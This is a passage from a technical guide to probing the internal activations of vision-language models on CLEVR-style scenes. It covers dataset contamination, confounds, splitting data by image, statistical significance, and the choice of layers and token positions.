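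To test whether their probes had learned details of one dataset, Theodoridis and colleagues built each concept with two different objects, such as a pedestrian and a traffic barrel for presence. They compared the probes' weight vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Vectors for the same concept were generally more similar than vectors for different concepts, although much less so for the direction an object faced. The probes for pedestrian presence and count, trained at a distance of five metres, also worked very well in most cases on real street photographs with pedestrians at about that distance. Simulator artefacts are unlikely to appear in real photographs, so this is good evidence that these probes didn't rely on them. The count probes could still have relied on the total area that pedestrians cover in the image,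 because it grows with the number of pedestrians in photographs too.

### Models that may have trained on CLEVR

A VLM may have seen the test material in training, because Johnson and colleagues published CLEVR's training and validation questions with their answers, and anyone can include them in a VLM's training data. Sheta and colleagues probed models including Qwen2-VL, InternVL, MiniCPM-o, LLaVA-1.5, BLIP-2 and PaliGemma. All of them are newer than CLEVR, so each could have been trained on this material, but their release dates don't show whether they were.

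To confirm whether a model was trained on CLEVR, a researcher can check the published list of training datasets for that exact version and for any earlier model it was built from. CLEVR may also appear under another name, as part of a larger collection or as a set of new questions about the old images. If the list names CLEVR, the model has been exposed to it. If the developers published only a partial list or none, the researcher should treat the model as possibly exposed.

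How much a model's earlier exposure to the dataset matters depends on the claim. If a probe recovers "green" from the activations of a model trained on CLEVR, the activations do carry that information. But the result is weak evidence that the model represents object colours in general, because it may have learned to represent them only in CLEVR-style images. Exposure is the biggest problem when comparing models, since one model's activations may give better probe scores because only that model trained on CLEVR.

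Rendering new scenes solves the narrowest part of this problem, since a model can't have memorised answers about pictures that didn't exist during its training. To test for memorisation, the researcher can render new scenes with the same settings and mix of objects as the public ones, then compare probe accuracy on the two sets. If the sets match, higher accuracy on the public images suggests memorisation. New questions with balanced answers also stop a model from using biases it may have learned from CLEVR's wording.

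New scenes in CLEVR's style solve only part of the problem, because a model exposed to CLEVR has had practice with its colours, shapes, materials and grey floor. The researcher can change the floor, the lighting and the objects, but a lower score on the new style may only mean that the new pictures are harder. Comparing the exposed model with one known not to have trained on CLEVR helps separate difficulty from familiarity. If both models lose five points, difficulty is the likely cause. If the exposed model loses 20 points and the other loses five, familiarity with the style probably contributed to the exposed model's original score.

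Newer datasets can also end up in training data once they are public. The *NumerosityVLM* dataset card cautions that training on the evaluation images may compromise the interpretation of results. Training a probe on these images doesn't train the VLM on them, because its parameters stay fixed, but a future VLM could be trained on them. Researchers can avoid depending on the public images by keeping the generating program and rendering a new set for each study.

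### Confounds, checks and repairs

| Confound | Diagnostic | Telltale result | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question wording | Train a classifier on the question alone | It beats uniform chance | Ask each question about images with every answer equally often, or use the classifier's score as the baseline |
| Number of objects, in a colour-presence task | Predict presence from the object count alone | Accuracy above 50% on balanced labels | Balance presence within each object count |
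| Colours present in the scene, in a target-colour task | Swap the target's colour with another object's | The prediction stays the same | Include both versions of each scene |
| Correlated attributes | Test on scenes with the usual pairing reversed | Accuracy falls only for the affected objects | Make all combinations equally common |
| Total area, in a number task | Train with object size fixed and test with total area fixed | The probe predicts nearly the same number for every image | Vary object size independently of number in training, and test on area-matched scenes |
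| Spread of the objects, in a number task | Test on scenes with the objects inside one fixed outline | Predictions stop rising with number | Vary spread independently of number |
| Shadows, reflections and hidden neighbours | Cover the target in both members of a pair and train again | Accuracy stays above chance | Move or change the neighbours and render again |
| Memorised images | Compare public scenes with matching new ones | Higher accuracy on the public scenes | Use new scenes |
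| Familiarity with CLEVR's style | Change the style and compare with an unexposed model | The exposed model loses more accuracy | Test in several styles, or restrict the claim to CLEVR-like scenes |

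## Dividing the data and planning the statistical test

Even a well-balanced question set can give a misleading score if the probe was trained on the test scenes. CLEVR has about ten questions per image, so choosing test questions at random puts many images in both the training and test sets. Researchers should instead split the data by image, so that all the questions about an image stay in the same set.

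### How often random division shares images

Suppose each image contributes *k* questions and the researcher draws 20% of the questions at random for testing, the share that Sheta and colleagues held out. A test question has *k* − 1 companions on the same image, and each of them also lands in the test data with probability 0.2. The probability that at least one lands in the training data is therefore

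1 − 0.2^(*k* − 1)

| Questions per image | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions that share an image with a training question | 80% | 96% | 99.8% | over 99.99% |

An attribute set has fewer questions per image than the full dataset. If the 9% of CLEVR questions that ask for a colour were distributed independently across images, about half of the test questions in a randomly divided colour set would share an image with a training question.

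Sharing images between the training and test sets inflates accuracy most when several questions concern the same object. "What colour is the small cylinder?" and "What colour is the metal cylinder?" have the same label in the two-object example scene, and their activations are probably similar. A probe with thousands of parameters can learn to associate "green" with another feature of that scene, such as the arrangement of its objects, and then get the second question right without decoding the colour. If the probe receives activations only from image tokens that precede the question, the training and test activations are identical. Labels that describe the whole scene, such as "contains something green", carry the same risk for every question about the image.

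If the second question asks about the large cube instead, remembering "green" is no better than guessing.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, measured the inflation on MSSBench, a dataset that pairs photographs with safe and unsafe requests. Each photograph keeps the same label whatever the request. Their probes took the averaged image tokens of Qwen3-VL-8B as input. When they split the data by the wording of the request, 58.5% of the records shared an image across the split.

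| | Images kept whole | Divided by request |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe items detected | 29.9% | 88.0% |
| AUROC | 0.899 | 0.982 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 0.5. The detection rates use a threshold intended to flag 5% of safe items. On VSCBench, a similar dataset where only 2% of records shared an image, dividing by request did not increase AUROC.

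Sharing images between the training and test sets doesn't always affect test scores much. *Where Does Proposal Selection Fail?* (2026) tested a small trained component that picks out the object a phrase describes. It scored 0.839 on photographs from its training data and 0.834 on photographs it had never seen, probably because a new phrase about a familiar photograph can refer to a different object. But it is hard to know in advance how much a probe will memorize, and keeping all examples from an image in the same set is easy when a program can render more images.

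CLEVR's official partition already does this, with 70,000 images for training, 15,000 for validation and 15,000 for testing. Because the official test images have no public scene graphs, a probing study has to set aside its own test images from the other 85,000. It should do so before building the attribute sets, so that each image has the same role in all of them. Question wording can still recur across the splits, as it does for 17,338 of CLEVR's 140,448 distinct validation questions, which also appear in the training data. This is harmless if the same wording has different answers on different images, which the study can check with the question-only baseline.

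### Edited copies and counterfactual pairs

The same rule applies to every picture made from one scene, including versions with new lighting, mirror images and counterfactual pairs. Zhang and colleagues assigned each image by a hash, a number computed from the image file. Identical files always get the same hash, but edited copies would get different ones, so the researcher should compute the hash from the original scene's identifier.

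Copies that keep the label inflate accuracy, as repeated questions do, but splitting a counterfactual pair between the training and test data can lower it. If the green version of a cylinder is in the training data and the red version is in the test data, a probe that has memorised the scene will wrongly predict green. Zhang and colleagues saw this with photographs that each appeared once with a harmless request and once with a harmful one. When these pairs were split, probes that memorised the image had an AUROC of 0.11 to 0.29 on Qwen3-VL-8B. A score far below chance is a good reason to check for split pairs.

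Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, used 355 pairs of construction-site images. Each pair showed the same worker pasted close to an excavator in one image and far from it in the other. Zhou divided the images into five folds, keeping each pair together, then trained a probe on four folds and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until every fold had been tested. Each image's prediction therefore came from a probe that had been trained on neither image in the pair. At the best layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the probe distinguished near from far with an AUROC of 0.824.

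This design prevents a probe from recognising individual scenes, but the probe can still rely on something that all the edited images have in common. Zhou applied the same probe to 140 unedited photographs, half of which showed a worker inside the excavator's operating radius, and the AUROC fell to 0.521. The photographs also had more workers, varied viewpoints and labels based on human judgement, so the result doesn't identify the cause of the drop. It does show that a probe's accuracy on new scenes of the same kind can be a poor guide to its accuracy on other scenes.

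### Holding out combinations of attributes

If a probe is supposed to read colour regardless of shape, the test data should include combinations of colour and shape that are absent from the training data. CLEVR-CoGenT, a version of CLEVR, already provides such combinations. In Condition A, cubes have four of the colours and cylinders have the other four. In Condition B, they swap palettes. Spheres have all eight colours in both conditions.

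In 2016, Johnson and colleagues trained question-answering systems on Condition A and found that the swap reduced accuracy on material much less than on colour. Their best system, which used attention to focus on parts of the image, fell by 34 percentage points on the colours of cubes and cylinders but only 9 on their materials, from 90% to 81%. The other systems' accuracy on material did not fall. Johnson and colleagues reason that a system trained on metal cubes and red metal objects can recognise the material of a red metal cube. Shape also gave no clue to the material in either condition, so there was no misleading association to learn.

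These systems took their image features from a network that had been trained on photographs and then frozen, so the parts trained on Condition A must have learned the link between shape and colour. A probe on a frozen VLM can learn the same link.

Suppose a probe must classify the colour of a green cube from Condition B. The colour information in the activation adds 2 to the score for green and nothing to the score for brown. But every cube in the training data was grey, blue, brown or yellow, so the probe has also learned to add 3 to the scores for those four colours whenever the activation indicates a cube. Brown then scores 3 and green scores 2, so the probe gets the colour wrong because of what it learned in training, even though the model has encoded green.

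To check whether the colour is readable at all, the researcher trains a second probe on scenes with every combination and tests it on new scenes of the same kind. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) use such a probe to check whether features contain a property, separately from their test on unseen combinations. The two probes need training sets of the same size.

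| Trained on A, tested on B | Trained and tested on all combinations | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | One linear rule reads the colour across shapes |
| Low | High | The colour is readable, but the rule learned from A does not transfer |
| Low | Low | A linear probe cannot read the colour here, even with every combination in training |

In the middle row, the errors help explain the failure. A probe that relies on shape will mostly misclassify green cubes as grey, blue, brown or yellow. Errors spread over all the colours suggest that the model encodes green differently in cubes and cylinders. Accuracy on spheres should stay about the same in both conditions, and if it falls, something other than the combinations of shape and colour has changed.

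The baselines also differ between conditions. A question that mentions the cube narrows its colour to four possibilities in Condition A, so a question-only classifier can score 25%. The same rule scores 0% in Condition B.

How well a probe transfers also depends on how the model arranges its activations. If each activation were exactly the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, the activation for a green cube would equal that for a green sphere, plus that for a brown cube, minus that for a brown sphere. All three of those combinations occur in Condition A. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) prove that when activations are sums of this kind, two combinations for each attribute value are enough to generalise to all the others. The pretrained models they tested, including CLIP, did better than chance on unseen combinations but were far from perfect.

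In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) show that a probe trained in the usual way will transfer to every unseen combination, and give the same predictions whichever valid training set it had, only if each representation is a sum of one vector per attribute and the directions for different attributes are at right angles. Their proof covers attributes with two values each. Real models met these conditions only partly, and those that came closer did better on unseen combinations.

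A probe can also fail on new scenes just because the activations have a different scale. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, trained probes to predict object positions from pictures in one drawing style and tested them on another. The average correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65, so much of the information transferred. But R², which also penalises predictions on the wrong scale, fell as low as −58.8. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. After the researchers rescaled the predictions using half of the new pictures, R² was 0.16 or 0.31, depending on which style the probes were trained on. They also point out that a linear probe can fail even when a model encodes the properties linearly, if the model packs many of them into overlapping directions.

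### Training, validation and test data

A probing study needs three groups of images. The researcher uses the training images to fit the probe's weights, *W* and *b*, and the validation images to make every other choice, including the layer, the token position, the strength of any penalty on large weights and when to stop training. The researcher uses the test images once, to score the resulting probe. *SAVERA* (2026), for example, trained its diagnostic probes on 12,000 photographs, with 2,000 others for validation and 5,000 for testing.

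Using the test data to choose a layer inflates the score because the best of many noisy results is partly lucky. Suppose a VLM has 36 layers and none of them encodes a two-valued attribute, so every probe's true accuracy is 50%. With 300 test items, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 2.9 points, and the best of 36 independent results will be about 56% on average. With 3,000 items, the best result will average about 52%. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the actual inflation is usually smaller.

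Published studies do not always use separate data to select models and report results. *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026) trains each probe for 20 passes through the data, keeps the version with the best validation score, and reports its results on the same validation data. In their 2025 experiments, Uselis and colleagues used the test set to choose the best version of each model. They disclosed this choice, which they made to give the models the most favourable conditions, but it means their scores are optimistic estimates.

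Zhou also picked the best layer using the same 355 pairs that provided the reported AUROC, which can inflate the score. The 95% interval was 0.799 to 0.846, so any inflation is probably small compared with the gap between the score and chance. Zhou avoided this problem in a later part of the study by using nested cross-validation, which makes every choice on four folds, evaluates the result on the fifth, and repeats this for each fold. This method is useful when there are too few images to set aside a separate validation group.

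For CLEVR-CoGenT, the validation images should come from Condition A. Choosing a layer based on results from Condition B would use information about the combinations meant to be held out for testing.

### Balanced accuracy and mean absolute error

Balanced accuracy, which stops common labels from inflating a score, has the formula

(1/*K*) × Σ (correct items with label *j* / all items with label *j*)

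*K* is the number of labels, and the sum runs over all of them. If 96% of scenes contain a metal object in the background, a probe that always predicts "metal" has an accuracy of 96%. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, the average of 100% on the scenes with such an object and 0% on the rest.

Balanced accuracy is still imprecise when one label is rare. With 3,000 test scenes, only 120 would have no metal in the background. If the probe is right about half the time on each label, the standard error of its balanced accuracy is 2.3 points. With 1,500 scenes for each label, it would be 0.9 points. Using equal numbers of each label is therefore better than correcting for unequal numbers afterwards.

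A regression probe that predicts the number of objects is usually scored by mean absolute error, the average distance between the prediction and the true count. If the true counts are 2, 3 and 5 and the probe predicts 2.4, 3.5 and 4, the errors are 0.4, 0.5 and 1, and the mean is about 0.63. If low counts are more common, the researcher should also calculate the error for each count and average those figures. Otherwise, a probe that does badly on crowded scenes can still have a low overall error. The baseline is the error from always guessing the median count in the training data, which is the best constant guess.

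### How large a difference has to be

Suppose a researcher compares two conditions, such as a short and a long description of the target, with 3,000 separate test items in each and accuracies near 50%. The standard error of each accuracy is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 3,000) = 0.0091, or 0.91 points

The standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or 1.29 points. To be significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level, a difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.5 points. Near 90% accuracy, where results vary less, about 1.5 points would be enough.

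This threshold is too small to use as the target difference when planning the number of items. If the true difference is exactly 2.5 points, the measured difference will fall below the threshold about half the time. To have an 80% chance of passing the test, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 3.6 points with 3,000 items per condition. Detecting a true difference of 2 points with the same reliability takes about 9,800 items per condition.

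These calculations assume that the items are independent, but questions about the same image often aren't. If a cylinder is badly lit, every question about it becomes harder. Assigning all questions about an image to the same split prevents leakage between training and test data, but questions about the same test image are still dependent.

With *m* questions per image and a correlation of *r* between the results for two questions about the same image, the variance of the accuracy is multiplied by

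1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

If *m* is 3 and *r* is 0.5, the variance doubles. The 3,000 questions from 1,000 images then give only as much precision as 1,500 independent questions, and the difference needed to pass the test rises from 2.5 to about 3.6 points.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a more general formula for language-model evaluations, which estimates the dependence within groups from the data and allows groups of different sizes. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, cites clustered standard errors more than three times as large as the naive ones in evaluations that sample several answers to each question.

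### Paired tests and resampling whole images

When two probes, such as those at layers 10 and 20, make predictions for the same 3,000 test items, a paired test is usually more sensitive than an unpaired one because items that are easy or hard for both probes no longer add noise to the comparison.

| | Layer 20 correct | Layer 20 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 10 correct | 1,260 | 240 |
| Layer 10 wrong | 300 | 1,200 |

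Layer 10 has an accuracy of 50% and layer 20 has 52%. The difference of 2 points would fail the unpaired test. McNemar's test uses only the 540 items on which the probes differ, and calculates

(300 − 240)² / (300 + 240) = 6.7

This exceeds 3.84, the threshold for a test at the 5% level, so the difference is statistically significant if the items are independent. For mean absolute error or any other score, the researcher can subtract one probe's score from the other's on each item and calculate the standard error of the mean difference.

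If several items share an image, the researcher can resample whole images, a method called the cluster bootstrap. A program draws 1,000 images at random, with replacement, from a test set of 1,000, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps every question about each drawn image and recalculates the difference between the two probes' scores. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives an approximate 95% interval, and the difference is significant at the 5% level if the interval excludes zero. For counterfactual scenes, the program draws all versions in a pair or set together.

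This procedure captures the uncertainty from the choice of test images but not from training the probe. A different random initialization or sample of training images could also change the result, so it is worth training each probe several times and reporting the spread.

Counterfactual pairs allow another sensitive comparison, which uses scores instead of right and wrong answers. Zhou asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B directly whether each construction scene was hazardous. The model answered correctly for both images in only 47 of the 355 pairs, mostly because it called both hazardous. But in 78.6% of pairs it gave the image with the nearby worker a higher probability of being hazardous, against the 50% expected if the worker's position made no difference. The same comparison works for a probe. If changing a cylinder from red to green usually raises the probe's score for green, the probe responds to the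 change even if its prediction is often wrong.

### Testing many layers and tasks

A study of 36 layers and five attributes involves 180 tests. If none of the effects were real, about nine tests would pass at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, which makes the threshold here about 0.03%. In the unpaired example with 3,000 independent items, this raises the required difference from 2.5 to about 4.7 points.

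The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni because it limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, rather than the chance of even one false positive. The researcher sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *i*-th with 0.05 × *i*/*m*. The largest p-value that is no greater than its threshold is significant, and so are all the smaller ones. With five p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.035 and 0.30, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first four are significant. Only the first would be significant under Bonferroni.

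Zhou used this procedure to test which of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 784 attention heads, the components that draw information from other token positions, distributed their attention differently in near and far scenes. After the correction, 419 heads passed. If there were no real differences, about 39 heads would have passed an uncorrected test by chance.

A researcher can also avoid most of the correction by planning fewer tests. If they use the validation data to select one layer for each attribute, only five tests remain. Even with a Bonferroni correction, the required difference in the same example is about 3.3 points. The researcher can still plot the test accuracy of every layer, as long as the main claims rest on the five comparisons chosen in advance.

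## Choosing which activations to read

Given an image of 576 tokens and a question of 14 tokens, a VLM with 32 language-model layers computes 18,880 activation vectors in those layers alone. A linear probe takes only one vector as input, so the researcher has to choose a component of the model, a layer, and either one token position or a way of combining several. If the choice is wrong, a colour probe may fail even though the model encodes colour elsewhere.

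### Vision encoder, projector or language model

A probe on a vision encoder that receives no text can show whether the encoder preserves the small cylinder's colour. But nothing in the encoder marks that cylinder as the target, so the researcher has to supply its location.

Probing just before and just after the projector shows whether a property is still readable when it reaches the language model. In Qwen3-VL-8B, *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* found almost no change between the encoder's last layer and the language model's input.

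The language model is the natural place to test the object claim and the answer claim, because its later positions can combine the picture with the question. But some VLMs don't put image tokens in the same sequence as the text. In Llama 3.2, only text vectors pass through the language model's layers, and they draw on the image vectors at fixed intervals. *Seeing Beyond Redundancy* (Hannan, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) leaves this model out of a layer-by-layer analysis of image tokens because those tokens don't change between layers.

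Zhou recorded activations from the 32 encoder layers, the projector and the 28 language-model layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B for the construction scenes. Probes detected a worker with an AUROC above 0.95 from about the eighth encoder layer. They were less accurate at detecting whether the worker was near the excavator, reaching an AUROC of at most about 0.70 in the encoder and a peak of 0.82 at language layer 21. Some of that rise may come from the choice of tokens, because Zhou averaged over every token. In the language model, that includes the prompt tokens, where the model can gather information about the relation it has been asked about.

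### Which layer

The best layer depends on the property being probed, so most studies train one probe per layer and plot the results. In *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026) did this for three VLMs on yes/no questions about simple pictures, words, documents and charts. The most accurate probe was often on an intermediate layer. They suggest that the last layers may specialize in predicting the next token and so represent the answer less clearly.

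A researcher who reads only the last layer can miss information present in earlier layers. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* tested flowcharts and found that probes at the question tokens could recover an arrow's direction from the middle layers but not from the final one. There is also reason to avoid the last layer at most positions, because only its vector at the final position affects the next token.

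Results from one component don't predict the pattern in another. *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?* (2026) cites earlier work in which the information needed for fine-grained recognition faded in the language model but stayed more stable in the vision encoder. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a loss inside the encoder. Its probes, trained on 50,000 photographs to predict the row and column of each image token, did well in the encoder's early layers and badly in its last ones, and accuracy was still low at the start of the language model.

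The model may still have information about where things are, because the image tokens arrive in a fixed order and their place in the sequence can convey position even if no single vector does. A probe that reads one vector at a time has no access to that order.

The order of text and image also affects which layer to read. In Song and colleagues' text-first prompts, when the prompt referred to an object, that object's image tokens shifted strongly towards its shape and colour, but only starting in late layers.

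### Four readings of the green cylinder

The next choice is the token position. Suppose the small green cylinder covers six of the 576 image tokens, and the prompt is "Is there a small cylinder in the image?"

| Reading | What the probe receives | What a high score supports | Why it may fail although the colour is encoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens | The average of 590 vectors | The activations, taken together, carry the cylinder's colour | The other 584 vectors can drown out the cylinder |
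| Mean over the target's patches | The average of six vectors | The image tokens covering the cylinder carry its colour | The model may store the colour at other positions |
| Last prompt token | One vector | The colour has reached the position where the reply begins | The model may not carry forward a colour that the question doesn't ask for |
| A separate probe for every position | One vector for each of 590 probes | The colour is readable at particular positions | Each image position has few training scenes in which the cylinder is there |

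Kawasaki and colleagues compared the last token with the mean over image tokens, the mean over question tokens and the mean over all tokens. The last token usually gave the highest accuracy. At its best layer in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, it reached 93% on questions about colours and shapes and 70% on questions about charts, where guessing gives 50%. The mean over question tokens often did better in early layers but declined towards the final layers, and accuracy with the mean over all tokens varied widely between models and tasks.

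Probes on the mean over image tokens scored close to 50% for most models and tasks. Kawasaki and colleagues suggest two possible explanations, that averaging may dilute local information and that the image came before the question. The order is enough to explain the result. For example, one question is "Is the background black?" When the image comes first, the activations at its tokens are the same whichever colour the question names, so a probe can't determine the answer from them. To test whether averaging also loses information, they would need a label that depends only on the image, such as the background's actual colour.

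### How averaging dilutes a small object

The mean over the image tokens is

(1/576) × (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*₅₇₆)

The cylinder takes up six of the 576 tokens, or about 1%. If changing the cylinder from green to red moves each of its six activations by a vector *v* and leaves the rest unchanged, the mean moves by only *v*/96.

A probe can compensate for a small movement with larger weights, but those weights also magnify everything else that varies in the same direction. Suppose the cube covers 60 tokens and a change in its colour moves each of them by a similar amount. The cube's colour then affects the mean ten times as strongly as the cylinder's. If both colours vary at random across scenes, the probe has to detect the cylinder's colour despite a much stronger signal from the cube's.

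If a colour probe fails on the image mean, the cause may therefore be the pooling and not the model. To check, the researcher can train the same kind of probe on the mean of the cylinder's six tokens. If that probe succeeds, the image tokens contained the colour and averaging over the whole image obscured it.

Averaging does less harm to information that the model spreads widely. Hannan and colleagues trained a small neural network as a probe for every position and layer of Molmo, an open VLM, using drawings of 1 to 200 flat shapes on a white background. Nearly every position predicted the number of shapes, so an average over positions should preserve that information. (The probes may have relied partly on the total area covered.)

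### Reading the target's own patches

A researcher can use the scene graph to find the cylinder's tokens automatically. LLaVA-1.5 divides a 336 × 336 pixel image into patches 14 pixels wide. If the box around the cylinder runs from pixel 140 to 182 horizontally and from 168 to 196 vertically, it covers columns 10 to 12 and rows 12 and 13, counting from zero. The first of these six patches is number 12 × 24 + 10 = 298 in the image sequence. If the model's software resizes, crops or pads the picture first, the researcher has to transform the box in the same way. Qwen3-VL combines each 2 × 2 block of patches into one token, so the researcher has to map the box onto a coarser grid.

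Selecting the six patches that cover the small cylinder gives the probe the object's location, which the model may not have identified. The probe then only has to recognise green, so it could score perfectly even if the model confused the cylinder with the cube. The result supports a claim about the colour stored at the cylinder's location, but not the claim that the model connects this colour with the words "small cylinder". To test that connection, the researcher needs to read activations from a position chosen without using the target's location, such as the last prompt token.

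The opposite error is also possible, because a model may store an object's properties outside its box. In LLaVA-1.5, *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* found that patches on the blank background predicted a shape's properties better than patches on the shape itself. The researchers suggest that background vectors have little content of their own, which leaves room for information from elsewhere. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a related pattern. It trained probes on the tokens of coloured squares to tell which of three positions a square occupied. When applied to every token in the picture, the probes produced strips instead of marking only the squares.

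Tokens outside the box are therefore worth testing too. Veikherman and colleagues separate the tokens inside and outside the box, and they apply the language model's own output step to image tokens instead of training a probe. This step ranks all the words in the model's vocabulary, so they can see how highly "green" ranks at each location and layer.

### Probing position by position

Training a separate probe for each image position works badly when the cylinder can be anywhere. With 3,000 training scenes and six tokens per cylinder, each position would contain part of the cylinder in only about 31 scenes. The researcher can instead keep the cylinder in one place, or train one probe per layer on the vectors from all positions and then measure its accuracy at each position.

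*Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* uses the shared design for image tokens. Its pictures are diagrams of five coloured shapes, called nodes, each labeled with a letter and connected by arrows. A typical question is "What color is node A?", followed by the eight possible colours. The procedure has four steps:

1. Generate 100 training diagrams for each answer, with the nodes in random places, and an equal number in which node A is missing. The label for the second group is "absent".
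2. Train one linear probe per layer on the vectors from all image positions. For the question, train a separate probe for every layer and token position, which is possible because every item in a task has the same wording.
3. Generate several test sets, again with 100 diagrams per answer. Within each test set, every node stays in the same place, so position 298, for example, always covers the same part of the layout.
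4. Calculate the accuracy at every position in each test set. For each layer, take the highest accuracy in each set and average these maxima over the sets.

The training set includes diagrams without node A to correct a mistake from a pilot experiment. The early probes scored 100% on some patches by outputting whatever colour the patch contained, whether or not it belonged to node A. That rule is always right at patches on node A, so choosing the best-scoring position afterwards selects those patches, and the selection step locates node A instead of the probe. With the extra diagrams in training, the probe has to distinguish a red node A from a red node in a diagram that has no node A.

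In Qwen3-VL-8B, the resulting maps showed that the colour and shape of node A were readable mostly around the node, and the accurate patches moved when the researchers moved the node. Counts were readable almost everywhere, including the background. Properties of the arrows between two nodes were hard to read from any single image token. In the question text, accuracy for most properties rose sharply at the words naming the target, which suggests that the model collects the relevant information there. A single average would hide these differences between positions. The study also compares the maps with the model's answers.

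However, choosing the best position on the test diagrams inflates the score, just as choosing the best layer on test data does. For a property with two values, such as whether an arrow is solid or dashed, the accuracy of a guessing probe on each test set of 200 diagrams has a standard error of 3.5 points. The best of 576 independent positions would therefore score about 61% by luck. As with layers, similarity between neighbouring positions reduces the inflation, but averaging the maxima over several test sets doesn't remove it.

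The study counts a probe as successful if its accuracy beats uniform chance, here 50%. That threshold does not account for the search over positions, which can raise the best score by luck. The "absent" label can instead push an uninformative position below 50%, because a probe that chooses it on a test diagram is always wrong. These effects matter little for a score near 100%, but they do matter for results such as the one on two-step paths between nodes, where accuracy at the question tokens was only slightly above the threshold and the researchers describe the information as weakly readable.

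Within each fixed layout, the researcher can use half of the diagrams to choose the best position and the other half to score it. Alternatively, the researcher can choose the position in advance, such as the patches on node A or the last word of its description.

### Flattening instead of averaging

Flattening joins several vectors end to end, so the probe can give each one its own weights. For example, the vectors (1, 2) and (3, 4) flatten to (1, 2, 3, 4), while their mean is (2, 3). Swapping the two vectors changes the flattened vector to (3, 4, 1, 2) but leaves the mean unchanged.

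Flattening makes the probe large. With 576 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, the probe would have about 2.4 million inputs and need almost 19 million weights to distinguish eight colours. It would also have to learn separately what green looks like at each position. Flattening is more practical for models that compress the image into a few vectors.

In *Lost in Space*, Pantazopoulos, Suglia and colleagues (2024) used it on the Q-Former, which replaces the simple projector in BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. A Q-Former starts with a fixed set of trained vectors, called queries, which collect information from the image features and can also use the text. The researchers flattened all the output vectors and trained a single linear layer on them, then repeated the training while also updating the Q-Former's parameters.

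| Task | BLIP-2, frozen | BLIP-2, trained with the probe | InstructBLIP, frozen | InstructBLIP, trained with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the box around a described object | 30.3% | 71.7% | 19.9% | 69.3% |
| Judge a caption about two objects' spatial relation | 65.0% | 80.5% | 55.7% | 77.0% |
| Judge which cell of a 3 × 3 grid an object is in | 69.5% | 81.4% | 63.1% | 80.9% |

Because the probe received every output vector, averaging can't explain the frozen Q-Former's low scores. Probing its intermediate layers gave no improvement either. The researchers conclude that spatial information was largely missing from the frozen output. BLIP-2's version did keep some of it, since it scored 65% and 69.5% on the two yes/no tasks, where guessing gives 50%.

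Only the frozen columns are probing results in the usual sense. The other columns show that a Q-Former can learn to pass on spatial information, but not whether the original one did. The findings concern two Q-Formers released in 2023 and don't apply to a model like Qwen3-VL, whose projector keeps the image tokens in a grid.

### Recording the activations correctly

The values in an activation can differ greatly in scale, so researchers usually standardise them before training. For each of the *d* values, they subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. Both figures should be calculated from the training items only, then applied unchanged to the validation and test items. Including the test items in the calculation would leak information about them into the probe's input and could hide a real difference between the training scenes and a new set. Zhou recalculated the mean and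 standard deviation for every training fold.

Vector length also varies between models, and often between components of one model. A linear probe has about four times as many parameters on vectors of 4,096 numbers as on vectors of 1,024, so it is better able both to find the colour and to fit noise. A researcher can make the comparison fairer by reducing both sets to the same length with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. The researcher should fit it on the training items and also report the full-length results, since those directions may not encode colour.

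Storage space often limits which activations can be saved. At two bytes per number, saving vectors of 4,096 numbers from 590 positions in each of 32 layers takes about 155 megabytes per item, or 1.5 terabytes for 10,000 items. Saving only the last position takes 2.6 gigabytes for the same 10,000 items. A sensible compromise is to save the last position, the image mean and the target mean for every item, and all positions for a small subset. The activations at individual positions can't be recovered from the means, so the researcher also needs to keep the images and the extraction code. Zhou lowered the image resolution to save memory when recording Qwen's activations, but the main test of Qwen's answers used the default resolution. Probe results and answers are easier to compare when both come from the same input.

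Researchers usually record activations with a hook, a short function that runs whenever a chosen part of the network finishes and copies its output. VLM-Lens, the toolkit that Sheta and colleagues built, automates this for many models. A hook can easily copy the wrong thing, and the probe will train on it without any error message. A few checks on one or two items catch most mistakes:

- **Shape.** The recorded array should have one row per token and *d* columns. If it has only one row, the hook may have run again while the model was generating its reply and overwritten the prompt's activations.
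- **Layer numbering.** In some software, layer 0 is the input to the first layer, and in other software it is that layer's output.
- **Normalisation.** Many models rescale each vector after the last layer. Hannan and colleagues recorded their final layer after this step and the earlier ones before it, and they attribute a sharp jump in their measurements to the difference.
- **Last position.** This is often a formatting marker that opens the model's turn, not the question mark. When the software pads short prompts to equal length, it can also be an empty filler token.
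- **Changed question.** If the image comes first, a new question should leave the image-token activations the same, apart from rounding, and change those at the last position.
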